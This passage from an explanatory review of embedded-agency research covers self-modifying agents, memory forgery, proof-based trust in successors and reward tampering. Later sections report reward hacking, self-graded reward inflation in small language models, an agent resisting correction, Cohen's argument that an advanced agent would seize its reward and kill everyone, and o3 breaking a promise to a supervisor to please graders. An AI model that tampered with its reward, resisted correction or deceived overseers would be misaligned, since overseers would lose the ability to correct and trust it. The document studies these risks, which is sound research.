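Here $h'$ is the history after the action and the next percept, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $V$ is the expected utility from then on. The hedonistic agent ($\text{he}$) judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant agent ($\text{ig}$) judges the whole future by its present utility function and assumes it will keep following its present policy $\pi$. The realistic agent ($\text{re}$) also uses its present utility function, but expects to follow the new policy $\pi_{t+1}$.

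Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it send a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the agent earns an average of 0.6 per step by playing well and discounts by a factor of 0.9. It can make one last good move while it sends the command. After that, it would have no reason to play well and would average 0.1 per step by its original utility function.

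| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of swapping it | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Swaps |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps the goal |

The hedonistic agent expects a utility of 1 at every step after the swap, which adds up to $1/(1-0.9)=10$. The ignorant agent thinks it will keep playing just as well, so it expects the same utility with or without the swap. The realistic agent expects 0.6 from its last good move and 0.1 per step after that, which adds up to $0.6+0.9\cdot\tfrac{0.1}{1-0.9}=1.5$.

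Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each row. For a hedonistic agent, setting the utility function to a constant 1 is always optimal, since no policy can have a higher value. The agent may then try to stop anyone from restoring its old goal. For an ignorant agent, replacing one modification with another leaves the value of its plan unchanged, so it may damage itself by accident. And if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy $\pi_1$, every later policy $\pi_t$ that it adopts satisfies

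$$Q^{\text{re}}_1\big(h\,\pi_t(h)\big)=Q^{\text{re}}_1\big(h\,\pi_1(h)\big)$$

on the histories that actually occur. The subscript 1 means that the original utility function judges both actions. The proof works one step at a time. If a new policy would do worse after some percept that might come, then adopting it has a lower expected value than keeping the old one, and an optimal policy would not adopt it. The agent may still change its code in harmless ways, for example to run faster.

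This theorem doesn't protect the chess program from every kind of cheating. A realistic agent whose original utility is its reward could still alter the chessboard program so that it always reports a win. Like the delusion box, this changes what the utility function receives but not the function itself.

The theorem also doesn't contradict the simpleton gambit, even though Orseau and Ring's agents are realistic in this sense. The theorem assumes that the agent's beliefs about percepts don't depend on which modifications it has made, but in the gambit they do, because the scientist reads the agent's code and rewards the change. Even then, the agent accepts only because its current utility function favors the result.

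AIXI is an ignorant agent, because it always plans as if it will go on taking the best action. This makes it more reckless than Orseau and Ring's agent when the scientist's offer might be false. If AIXI expects to resume honest work after a failed operation, it calculates that a false offer would lose it only one step. It would then accept even if the chance that the offer was genuine were only about 1 in 1,001, although it should accept only if that chance is better than even. AIXI would be more careful if it had learned that its choices stop having an effect after such an operation.

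Realistic planning has drawbacks too. If the designers gave the agent the wrong utility function, it will resist correction, like the earlier agent that avoided its user and kept collecting rocks. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people want, it has a reason to stop learning. It may also remove any random exploration from its code, since exploring usually lowers its expected utility. An ignorant agent has no reason to do any of this.

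### Proving that a change is safe

A realistic agent has to predict what its new code would do, and Everitt and colleagues assume that it can. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an earlier design for a self-improving program, changes its code only when it has proved that the change will increase its expected utility. Orseau told MIRI that he liked the design but doubted it was practical. The machine has to search for a proof for every improvement it considers, and he estimated very roughly that this makes the search double-exponential. Proofs about improvements at some unknown future step are even harder. He thought simulating the future up to a fixed horizon might work better, but remarked that this begins to look like an approximation of AIXI.

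More computing power would not solve all of this. *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) uses a model similar to Orseau and Ring's to study agents that approve a change only if they can find a suitable proof. A system that reasons too freely about itself becomes inconsistent and might approve obviously bad changes. If its designers restrict this reasoning too much, it can't approve obviously good changes.

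### A game that AIXItl can't win

Nate Soares built a game to show that an agent sometimes has to edit itself to succeed. The game takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid where robots can inspect each other's programs. A robot named Rob starts in the left cell with cargo worth \$1, and another named Omega starts in the right cell with cargo worth \$100. After five steps, Rob's score is the value of everything that robots in the left cell are carrying.

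Omega will trade its cargo for Rob's, but only if it can see in advance that Rob will keep the bargain. It can't simulate all of Rob's program, so it checks the first eight registers of Rob's memory. They have to contain a short program in a fixed form that drops the cargo and then waits for a turn. To win, Rob has to do the following:

1. Move to the right cell.
2. Rewrite its registers in the form that Omega requires.
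3. Drop its cargo, while Omega drops its own.
4. Pick up Omega's cargo.
5. Return to the left cell.

A small hand-written program can do all of this, but AIXItl, the computable relative of AIXI, can't, however much memory Rob has and however often it plays. Soares runs AIXItl on Rob's machine in the obvious way, with one register for percepts and another for actions. Its actions can move Rob around and lift things, but they can't rewrite the registers that hold its program, so it never makes the trade, even by accident.

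The game may seem unfair, because Omega reads Rob's code and insists on a particular form. Soares replied with another game, in which Omega only measures Rob's temperature. Both players get 2 if they cooperate. Rob can get 3 by exploiting Omega, but finding out how takes a long calculation that heats up its machine. When Omega detects heat, it defects and both get 1. A sensible Rob would avoid the calculation. AIXItl runs through a huge number of programs at every step, whatever action it ends up choosing, so it always heats up its machine and gets 1.

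Some readers objected that AIXItl could easily win the first game from outside Botworld by writing Rob's program. Soares agreed, and said his point was that AIXItl fails only when it runs inside the world it acts on.

Another suggestion was to connect AIXItl's output to its program registers. It could then edit itself, but after the first edit it might no longer be AIXItl, and none of Hutter's theorems would apply to it. AlexMennen expected it to wreck its own code almost immediately, and thought any agent would do the same if it could edit itself before it knew much about its world; the hand-written program wins because its author knew the rules.

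The strongest objection came from a commenter who proposed running AIXItl inside a wrapper that treats each of its outputs as a temporary program. The wrapper backs up AIXItl, runs the program until it halts, and then restores the backup. AIXItl's action can now be a program that fills the eight registers as Omega requires, makes the trade and goes home. Omega doesn't care what the other registers contain, so the backup can stay there. AIXItl might even do well in the temperature game, if it finished its calculations and left a simple program to play before Omega took a measurement.

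This shows that AIXItl can win without any change to Hutter's definition, so Soares's result depends on how he connected it to the machine. But the wrapper's designer has to know in advance that the contents of the registers matter. AIXItl also doesn't know that it depends on the backup. If another robot offered it a reward for erasing that part of memory, AIXItl could accept and expect to carry on as before.

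### Agents that make mistakes

Everitt and colleagues' guarantee for realistic agents assumes perfect optimisation. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if the agent's choice can fall short of the best by a small amount $\varepsilon$. They prove that by step $t$, the agent may have changed itself into one that loses up to

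$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

in expected future utility, compared with keeping its original policy.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the most the agent can ever expect is 10. Losing everything from 66 steps ahead lowers its current expected value by only $10\cdot0.9^{66}$, or just under 0.01. An agent with an error of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ might therefore adopt code that works well for 66 steps and then fails completely. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same error allows total failure after 917 steps.

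Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous than careless optimisation. If an agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to $\varepsilon$ at each step, it loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.2 in the first example. This limit doesn't grow with time, and it is the same for agents that can't modify themselves. Losses from errors in the agent's beliefs or discount factor also have limits that don't grow with time.

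Tětek and colleagues describe the worst case, which not every careless agent will reach. They also assume that nobody corrects the agent along the way. The loss never exceeds $\varepsilon$ by the agent's own discounted standard, but it matters to people who care about the distant future and chose a discount factor only to make the calculation manageable.

Self-modification can also damage an agent's ability to learn. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives the example of a program that sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial, and raises the polynomial's degree whenever that improves its results. With 20 data points, a polynomial of degree 19 can fit any labels, including random ones. A perfect fit is then no reason to trust the program's prediction for the 21st point, even though every change looked like an improvement.

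Wang and colleagues measure this flexibility by a family's capacity, the largest number of points its members can label in every possible way. They prove that a program keeps its guarantee of learning from a limited number of examples, whatever the source of the data, if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of everything its editing rule could lead to. They propose accepting a change only if it improves results on fresh data by a set margin and keeps capacity below a limit that depends on the amount of data.

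AIXI's hypotheses have no such limit, since they include every computable environment, yet AIXI can learn to predict well by giving less weight to longer programs. Its guarantee is weaker, because the number of errors it may make grows with the length of the true program. The theorem also assumes that the examples are independent and come from a fixed source, whereas an agent's actions usually affect what it sees next.

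*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the result to human feedback, which is also a limited set of examples. If an agent's edits to itself have made it too flexible for the amount of feedback it gets, it may learn each correction without changing its behavior in similar cases, even if it doesn't resist correction.

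## When memory and computation belong to the environment

Even an agent that never edits its code depends on its memory. On a physical machine, AIXI's history would be a file that someone else might change. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) asked what happens when the environment can rewrite all of an agent's memory, even if the agent has unlimited computing power.

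In their model, the environment gives the agent a complete memory at each step instead of a single new percept. The memory is a history of actions and observations, and parts of it may be false. The agent doesn't suspect this, so it acts as if the history were true. The environment can't change the agent's code. A memory is genuine if the environment has only ever added to it, one action and one observation per step, and counterfeit otherwise.

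### Catching a forgery

A deterministic agent can test its memory by working out what it would have done after each recorded observation. If a recorded action differs from the one it would have taken, the memory is false. Suppose the agent always presses Left after a green lamp and Right after a red one. If its memory contains a red lamp followed by Left, someone has changed the record of the lamp or the action.

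Hardened AIXI does the same calculation but assumes the percepts are correct, whereas this agent checks them against the recorded actions. The check works only if the agent's code is intact and the machine carries out the agent's choices. For the robot in the contaminated room, radiation might cause a mismatch by changing "scrub" to "drop", even if the percepts are correct.

The environment can alter the agent's memory in some ways that the agent can't detect. For example, it can let the agent run for ten steps, delete the last five from its memory, and change the last remaining observation. Every action still in the memory is the agent's real response to what came before it, so the agent finds nothing wrong. If the environment repeats this for 1,000 steps, it will have altered the memory 100 times, and the agent will remember only 500 steps. The environment will also have seen how the agent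 behaved during the 500 forgotten steps. An interrogator with this power could try one question after another without the agent ever knowing how much it had revealed.

With a reliable clock, the agent could detect the steps missing from its memory. The environment would then have to replace them with invented ones, which requires predicting how the agent would have acted in a past that never happened. No computable environment can predict an ideal agent in every situation, but it can predict one whose behavior has settled into a computable pattern. Orseau and Ring describe an environment that keeps two histories, one in which the agent has only ever observed 0 and one in which it has only ever observed 1. Once the agent's behavior in both has become computable, the environment can keep extending both and swap one for the other at every step.

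Orseau and Ring argue that an environment able to predict an agent's actions could forge its memory. They expect this to work on a prediction-seeking agent, and on a reward-maximiser in environments where it stops exploring. AIXI's tendency to stop exploring therefore makes its memory easier to forge, though it also makes AIXI less likely to destroy itself by experimenting. A knowledge-seeking agent would fall for only a finite number of forgeries, they argue, because its behavior never becomes fully predictable. If it did, a world could differ from the real one only after actions the agent never takes, and the agent would never tell the two apart. That would contradict Orseau's earlier proof about how well such an agent learns. Orseau and Ring don't fully prove these claims, and they admit that a forger might find a way to turn one consistent history into another without predicting the agent.

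Encrypting the memory would help only in environments that let the agent change its contents. Hibbard proposes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the agent keep a small secure memory, which the environment can neither read nor alter. This would restore a small part of the private work tape that the agent has in Hutter's model. The secure memory could hold the keys to codes that authenticate everything else. The agent could then detect forged data, but it couldn't recover what the forger had deleted. It would also have a strong reason to protect the secure memory.

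### A world where flipping a coin is better

Orseau and Ring also prove that some environments of this kind defeat every deterministic agent. Suppose the agent has two buttons, Left and Right, and at each step the environment replaces the agent's whole memory with a record of its latest reward.

1. At the first step, the agent gets 0 whichever button it presses, and its memory becomes "0".
2. At the second step, the environment records which button the agent presses, gives it 0 again, and resets its memory to "0".
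3. From then on, pressing the recorded button brings a reward of 0 and the note "0". Pressing the other button brings a reward of 1 and the note "1".

A deterministic agent always takes the same action when its memory is the same. It pressed some button at the second step when its memory was "0", so it presses that button again at the third step, gets another "0", and so on forever, for an average reward of 0. An agent that flips a coin at every step presses the other button half the time and averages 1/2.

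With $|A|$ actions to choose from, an agent that picks at random avoids the recorded action with probability

$$1-\frac{1}{|A|}$$

Orseau and Ring give the average as $1/|A|$, and Hibbard repeats this figure, but it seems to be a slip. That would be the average if only one action brought a reward, but here all actions except one do, so the average is $1 - 1/|A|$. The two formulas agree for two actions, but for ten actions the average is 0.9 rather than 0.1. The correction strengthens the theorem, because the random agent's advantage then approaches 1, the largest possible, as the number of actions increases.

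An agent designed for this world could do better than the coin by pressing Right 99% of the time when its memory is "0" and always pressing Left when its memory is "1". The environment will probably record Right. Eventually the agent presses Left, receives the note "1", and keeps pressing Left for a reward of 1 at every step. Its long-run average reward is about 0.995, so it needs only enough randomness to move past the first note.

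The deterministic agent fails because it can't remember what it has tried. As *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) notes, an agent that remembers everything loses nothing by being deterministic, so AIXI doesn't need to randomize in Hutter's framework. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) shows that an agent without memory can do better by randomizing. In its example, the agent has to press two buttons alternately. The right button gives a reward of $R$ and the wrong one gives $-R$, but the agent sees the same thing every time. If it always presses the same button, it gets $R$ at most once and $-R$ at every step after that. Choosing between the buttons with equal probability raises its average reward to 0. If it could remember its last press, it would alternate and get $R$ at every step after at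 most one mistake.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) discusses a puzzle about a driver with the same trouble, who wants to leave a road at the second exit but can't remember passing the first. A fixed rule fails, because always turning means taking the first exit and never turning means missing both. Flipping a coin at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the best the driver can do.

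### How much should an agent trust its memory?

An agent that knows about forgeries has to ask which worlds would have given it the memory it now has. It can't be sure how many steps have passed, because the step count could be false too. For an agent that only watches, Orseau and Ring suggest giving a memory $m$ the probability

$$\rho^*(m)=\sum_q w_q\sum_{t\,:\,q_t=m}\gamma_t$$

where $q_t$ is the memory that program $q$ writes at step $t$, and the weights $\gamma_t$ add up to one. Each program gets credit for every step at which it would produce this memory.

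Suppose the memory is a row of 20 ones. One program adds a single one at each step, so it produces this memory only at step 20. Another writes the same 20 ones at every step, so if it is the true program, the past recorded in the agent's memory never happened. If $\gamma_t=2^{-t}$, the first program gets a credit of $2^{-20}$ and the second gets 1. The second program could therefore be 20 bits longer than the first and still be just as probable.

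This conclusion depends heavily on the weights. Orseau and Ring also consider $2^{-K(t)}$, where $K(t)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs the number $t$. These weights fall much more slowly, so the agent has less reason to doubt a long past. Orseau and Ring suspect that there may be no uniquely correct choice of weights.

Actions make the problem harder. To choose an action now, the agent has to predict what it will do later, when it may have forgotten this moment. Its later self will, in turn, have to guess what the agent is doing now. Orseau and Ring stop this regress by averaging over every sequence of actions the agent could have taken, as if it had chosen all its past actions at random.

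### Moving the agent into the world

The memory paper leaves the agent's code and computation outside the environment. In their companion paper on space-time embedded intelligence, Orseau and Ring move those inside as well. They start from a measure of intelligence by Shane Legg, who scored each policy by its average reward over all computable environments, with more weight for simpler ones. AIXI has the highest score but would never finish calculating its first action. Stuart Russell had suggested looking instead for the best program that a particular machine can run in the time available. Orseau and Ring combine the two ideas and then remove the barrier between agent and environment in stages:

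| Agent | Where its code and memory are | What runs its code |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded and self-modifying | In a protected space of $l$ bits | A separate machine, for $t$ steps per cycle |
| Space-embedded | In the environment, which can rewrite them | A separate device with unlimited power |
| Space-time-embedded | In the environment, which can rewrite them | The environment |

In each cycle, the bounded agent receives only the latest observation. It outputs an action and the policy it will use in the next cycle, and it must store any memories in that new policy. If the agent runs out of time, the machine takes a default action. Nobody could compute which program is best by this definition, but the machine can run that program.

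Like the mortal agents in the previous section, the space-embedded agent only proposes its next policy. Since the environment can write anything into the agent, Orseau and Ring no longer need a separate channel for observations. The agent sees a red lamp by becoming a policy that has "red lamp" stored in it. Actions don't need a channel either, because the environment can read them from the policy.

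For the space-time-embedded agent, the environment also does the computing. The time limit is then unnecessary, because the physics of the environment determines how much the agent can calculate. All that remains is a sequence $\pi_1,\pi_2,\dots$, the contents of one block of memory at successive moments. Its value is

$$V(\pi_{1:t})=\sum_{\pi_{t+1}}\rho(\pi_{t+1}\mid\pi_{1:t})\Big[\gamma_{t+1}\,u(\pi_{1:t+1})+V(\pi_{1:t+1})\Big]$$

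where $\rho$ gives the probability of the next contents, $u$ is the utility function and $\gamma$ sets how much each step counts. The best agent is

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{l}}V(\pi_1)$$

where $\Pi^{l}$ contains every starting program of at most $l$ bits. This limit is the longest program its programmers are prepared to write, and the agent may grow beyond it later.

The new definition has only one maximum, at the start, where the programmers make the choice, whereas AIXI's equation has one at every future step. The environment computes everything the agent does afterwards, including its deliberation.

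Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbors. The programmers choose the starting states of the cells in a small square, and the cells around it can start in any state. Utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern that starts inside the square, the agent's "heart", survives, and 0 afterwards. The heart may drift far from where it started, and small moving patterns called gliders may come in from outside and destroy it. If a square that does nothing keeps its heart for 100 steps on average, and one that detects gliders and avoids them keeps it for 1,000, the second is the better agent. With enough cells, the best square might have to learn about its surroundings in sophisticated ways, but it doesn't need to contain a description of the heart or any information that the heart's survival matters.

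### What AIXI's framework leaves out

A space-embedded agent can predict that people will give it new sensors or faster code, which AIXI can't do because its hypotheses don't include the code that computes its choices. A space-time-embedded agent can also consider how its actions will affect the chip it runs on. If an anvil falls on the chip, the next $\pi$ is whatever is left in that block of memory. The probability of this depends on $\rho$, just as AIXI's decision about the anvil depends on its prior, but the event needs no special treatment.

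The new definition can also distinguish programs that always choose the same action but calculate it differently. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a game much like the one in which Omega measures Rob's temperature. An agent can take one prize from a box, or break the box's code and take all ten, but the box destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Suppose one program searches for the code and overheats, while another already has the code stored. Both try to take ten prizes, but the first gets 0 and the second gets 10. In Hutter's framework, the environment receives only the action, so it would have to give both programs the same reward.

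An environment that can read code can give a particular program lower rewards. For any agent, there is an environment that gives it a reward of 0 forever and gives every other agent 1. The agent can't change this, even though a copy of it with one useless extra instruction would get full reward. So no reward-maximising agent can match every other agent in every environment, even in the long run. Orseau and Ring look for the agent with the highest average value under $\rho$, so a few such environments don't matter much if $\rho$ gives them little weight.

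### Is the framework too general?

Wyeth and Hutter accept that this framework seems to include all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. They prefer reflective AIXI, which keeps more of Hutter's structure.

Much of the difficulty is in choosing $\rho$. AIXI's equation includes a prior and a rule for learning from percepts. Orseau and Ring allow $\rho$ to be a universal prior adjusted for what people know, but they don't specify it, and they admit that "we greatly lack insight" into it. Hibbard concludes that the framework can't be the basis of a solution because it provides no way to calculate the probabilities in $\rho$. Soares adds that the framework is little help in understanding how an embedded agent should learn, since the programmers have to put their own beliefs about the world into $\rho$ before they can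 compare programs.

Orseau answered two other criticisms in his interview with MIRI. Some people worried that an arbitrary block of bits has no inputs or outputs, and so loses what makes something an agent. He replied that the real world is like this, since an intelligent program might copy itself and spread its parts over many computers and robots, and nobody could say where the single agent was. Others thought the framework was too hard to work with. He said that critics should "blame the real world", because he and Ring had wanted a description closer to reality, not one that made theorems easy.

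These replies justify the framework as a description of the problem, but they don't help anyone find $\rho$. Someone who wants to build an agent still has to know what the world is likely to do with each starting program, which the definition doesn't specify.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) recovers inputs and outputs by adding the modest assumption that each part of the environment changes according to its immediate surroundings, as in the Game of Life. Anything that influences a block of cells must then act through the cells around it. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if those cells serve as the block's inputs, the block is equivalent to an ordinary agent that receives observations and sends actions. They also address how to learn with limited capacity in a world that is always larger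 than the agent, a problem Orseau and Ring left out. They propose rewarding an agent for behavior that grows more complex but stays predictable from its own experience. By that standard, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could.

### Agents that trust their successors

Orseau and Ring expected another objection, that an embedded agent changes its environment just by thinking, so when it calculates the effects of its actions, it has to include the effects of the calculation. They replied that their definition avoids this problem because it compares the values of all the starting programs and picks the best, and that program will deal with self-reference as far as is useful.

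This works for the definition, but someone inside the world still has to find the program. Fallenstein and Soares point out that an agent choosing its own next version is in the same position as its original programmers. AIXI assumes that its future self will choose well, but an agent that treats its successor as part of the environment has to establish that the successor will do so.

One model of a self-modifying agent has a safe default action and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent accepts a suggestion only if it comes with a proof that the result will be at least as good as the default. Suppose the suggestion is to create a successor that works in the same way. The natural argument for accepting it would be that the successor will act only on proofs, that whatever it proves is true, and that it is therefore safe.

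The second step causes the trouble. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "the statement $\varphi$ has a proof". To trust a successor that uses the same rules of proof, the agent needs to prove $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$ for the statements its successor might rely on. Löb's theorem, from 1955, implies that if a sufficiently strong system proves

$$\Box\varphi\to\varphi$$

then it also proves $\varphi$. If the agent could trust every proof of the form "this action is at least as good as the default", it could therefore prove that every action is at least as good as the default, and it would approve anything. If it uses standard mathematics instead, it can't establish this trust, and it rejects successors that are obviously safe. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle.

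The procrastination paradox illustrates the danger of an agent trusting its future self too much. An agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that its future self will either press the button or find a proof that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed even if it waits, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every step, so it never presses the button.

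An agent that preferred an earlier press would have a reason not to wait, but Löb's theorem would still apply to its other decisions. Replacing proofs with probabilities may not help either, because Fallenstein and Soares report that one such system runs into almost the same paradox. An agent that uses standard mathematics does press the button, because it can't prove that waiting is safe. The same limitation stops it from approving harmless improvements to itself.

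One partial solution gives each successor a weaker set of axioms than the agent that created it. The agent can then trust its successor's proofs, but if it starts seven levels up, it can justify only seven rewrites. A better solution limits this trust to claims that a computer can check up to any given time, such as "the AI does not destroy the world before step $t$". An agent can then justify any number of rewrites, and Fallenstein and Soares show how to put comparisons of discounted utility into the required form. They still consider a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

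Others have tried to restrict what the agent can change or how it reasons. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief face the same obstacle, and proposes two that avoid it.

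## Do trained systems tamper with their reward?

AIXI would use a delusion box because its equation selects actions that maximize the reward it receives. Nobody writes such an equation into a language model. Developers first train the model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a set of automatic tests. AIXI receives its reward as part of every percept, but a language model usually doesn't receive its score as input.

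Trained models still find ways to score well without doing what their developers wanted. People call this reward hacking, a term that covers three different behaviors:

| Behavior | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flawed task | Earns a high score in a way the designers didn't intend | A boat in a racing game circles to collect power-ups and never finishes the race |
| Changing the reward signal | Alters the score, or the program that computes it | A language model edits its reward function so that it always returns 100 |
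| Falsifying its own observations | Alters its evidence about the world | The coffee robot shows itself a picture of coffee |

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for MIRI, describes the boat, and the second example comes from Anthropic's account of a 2024 experiment. The boat's score worked as designed, but the designers had chosen it badly. AIXI would circle too, even without a delusion box, which lets an agent change its reward or its view of the world. Only the other two behaviors match what the box allows.

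### Is the reward a message or the goal itself?

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a sufficiently advanced agent will interfere with its reward even if nobody gives it a delusion box. Their ideal agent has to learn its goal from observations such as rewards. A person sends a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, and the agent has to work out what. It may conclude that the sending of the reward is itself what satisfied the person, and "no observation can refute that".

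Suppose the coffee robot's owner presses a button whenever there is coffee on the desk, and the button sends the robot a reward of 1. The robot's history fits both the hypothesis that reward comes from coffee and the hypothesis that it comes from the button. The robot can test them by pressing the button while the desk is empty. If it receives a 1, that contradicts the coffee hypothesis. If the owner has stopped the button from working when the robot presses it, the reward might still come from the signal in the wire or the number in the robot's memory. The owner can't rule out these possibilities by telling the robot that only coffee counts, because rewards are this robot's only evidence about its goal.

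Cohen defends the argument in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. It rests on six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent:

1. It can think of hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person can.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong initial bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the physical reward signal.
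4. It can cheaply test this hypothesis against the one its designers intended.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. It can probably beat a weaker agent at any game it is possible to win.

The last two assumptions make tampering dangerous to people. An agent that plans far ahead has a reason to secure its reward against anyone who might interfere, and under these assumptions it would probably succeed. Cohen concludes that it would kill everyone, and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 39% or more if developers deploy human-level AI by 2070.

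The argument does not apply to some agents. A program that has only ever seen chessboards probably violates assumption 3, because "the world is a chessboard" is a much simpler hypothesis than "the world is a planet with a computer that simulates chess". An agent that cares only about the near future may violate assumption 4, because even a short experiment uses up much of the time it cares about. Cohen expects neither exception to cover most advanced agents, since people will want systems that work in the real world and plan ahead.

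### Reward as a way of shaping behavior

The best-known objection comes from *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022). If we train a robot to put trash in a can by pressing a reward button each time it succeeds, the reward strengthens whatever led to the success, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. None of this need involve the button. The robot may later learn that pressing the button would change its own behavior. But by then it is trying to put trash away, and it has a reason not to press the button because it can foresee that a robot trained to press buttons would leave the trash on the floor.

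The realistic agent in the earlier section on self-modification reasoned the same way when it kept its chess goal because it judged the change by that goal. Turner also describes how a trained system might come to have such a goal.

Turner points out that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also favors robots that seek red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes but did not produce people who care mainly about doing so.

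Mathematical guarantees that reinforcement learning finds the best policy don't establish whether trained systems will tamper with their reward. They typically require the system to try every action, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself. Turner accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but sees no reason to think that trained systems become more like AIXI as they improve.

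Cohen treats this as an objection to assumption 1, but Turner's robot has the right hypothesis about the button and still doesn't press it. Turner instead disputes that the agent plans in order to get reward, a premise that comes before all six assumptions.

Cohen does argue for that premise. In Cohen's example, an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to find out what produces reward in each game and then do more of it. Cohen expects an agent that has learned this strategy to try it elsewhere. People don't generally seek their brain's reward signal in this way, but Cohen thinks this is because many human desires are innate rather than learned through reinforcement.

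The video games show that a capable agent must sometimes use reward as evidence of success, but not that it would prefer the reward to the success. Someone can try hard to raise their score in a game without wanting to edit the number on the screen.

Turner's argument applies to training methods that adjust behavior directly, without planning over predicted rewards, but Turner had not yet analysed systems that start from a pretrained language model. The trash robot learns to handle trash before it knows anything about reward, whereas a language model has read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Training could therefore strengthen reasoning about them from the start. Turner describes how an agent could come to care about reward this way, if it already makes some decisions for the sake of reward and those decisions lead to reward.

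### Models that grade themselves

The nearest experiment to a delusion box is one in which a model writes its own score. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds, under one of three conditions:

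- The model answered, and its reward was an outside measure of accuracy.
- The model answered and graded itself, but its reward was still the outside measure.
- The model answered and graded itself, and its grade was its reward.

Africa and Ting predicted the result. They argued, much as Ring and Orseau did, that an agent that maximises reward will always inflate its grade as long as honest work earns less than a top grade.

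On the summary task, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 when it set its own reward, while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. When the reward came from an outside measure, both were about 0.20. The gap between self-assigned grade and accuracy reached 0.92 when the grade was the reward, compared with 0.55 when it wasn't. The 0.55 gap may partly reflect how accuracy was measured, by counting words shared with a reference summary, because many good summaries score low on that measure. But the measure was the same in both conditions, so it can't explain the difference.

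Grades were less inflated for the film reviews, by about 0.20. Mistral still got about three quarters of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can cheat on its score and also do the task.

The experiment confirms that a reward stops tracking the task when the model assigns it to itself, but the result is consistent with both Cohen's view and Turner's. The training algorithm strengthens whatever behavior comes before an unusually high reward. If a model gives itself a high grade, the algorithm makes high grades more likely, whether or not the model understands what the grade is for. Cohen would expect inflated grades from an agent that seeks reward, and Turner would expect them from one that has only acquired a habit. The models also didn't need to break into their reward mechanism, because the experimenters had made the grade the reward.

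### What a model believes its grader wants

To separate a habit from an interest in reward, one can change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behavior changes too. Researchers at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They took two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents reported that graders reward some behavior $f$ while OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies do $f$:

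$$\text{gap}=\text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants }f)-\text{rate}_f(\text{leadership wants }f)$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader, and a negative gap means it sides with the leadership. A fixed habit would produce no gap.

In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then finds that it can't finish its task without it. Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both saved during reinforcement learning and before any safety training:

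| Version of o3 | Breaks its promise if it believes graders reward finishing the task | Breaks its promise if it believes graders reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both sets of documents discuss honesty, which may have made the models more honest overall, but this can't explain the difference between the copies. The late version also broke its promise nearly 90% of the time before it had read any documents.

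The pattern extended to harmless choices of coding style. During training, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers. Its choices between other authorities, including a fictional EU regulation, changed much less, so training had increased the grader's influence in particular. The effect was also larger in models that had learned to cheat. For one coding preference, the average gap was 33 points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in a version that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. A similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5 changed far less.

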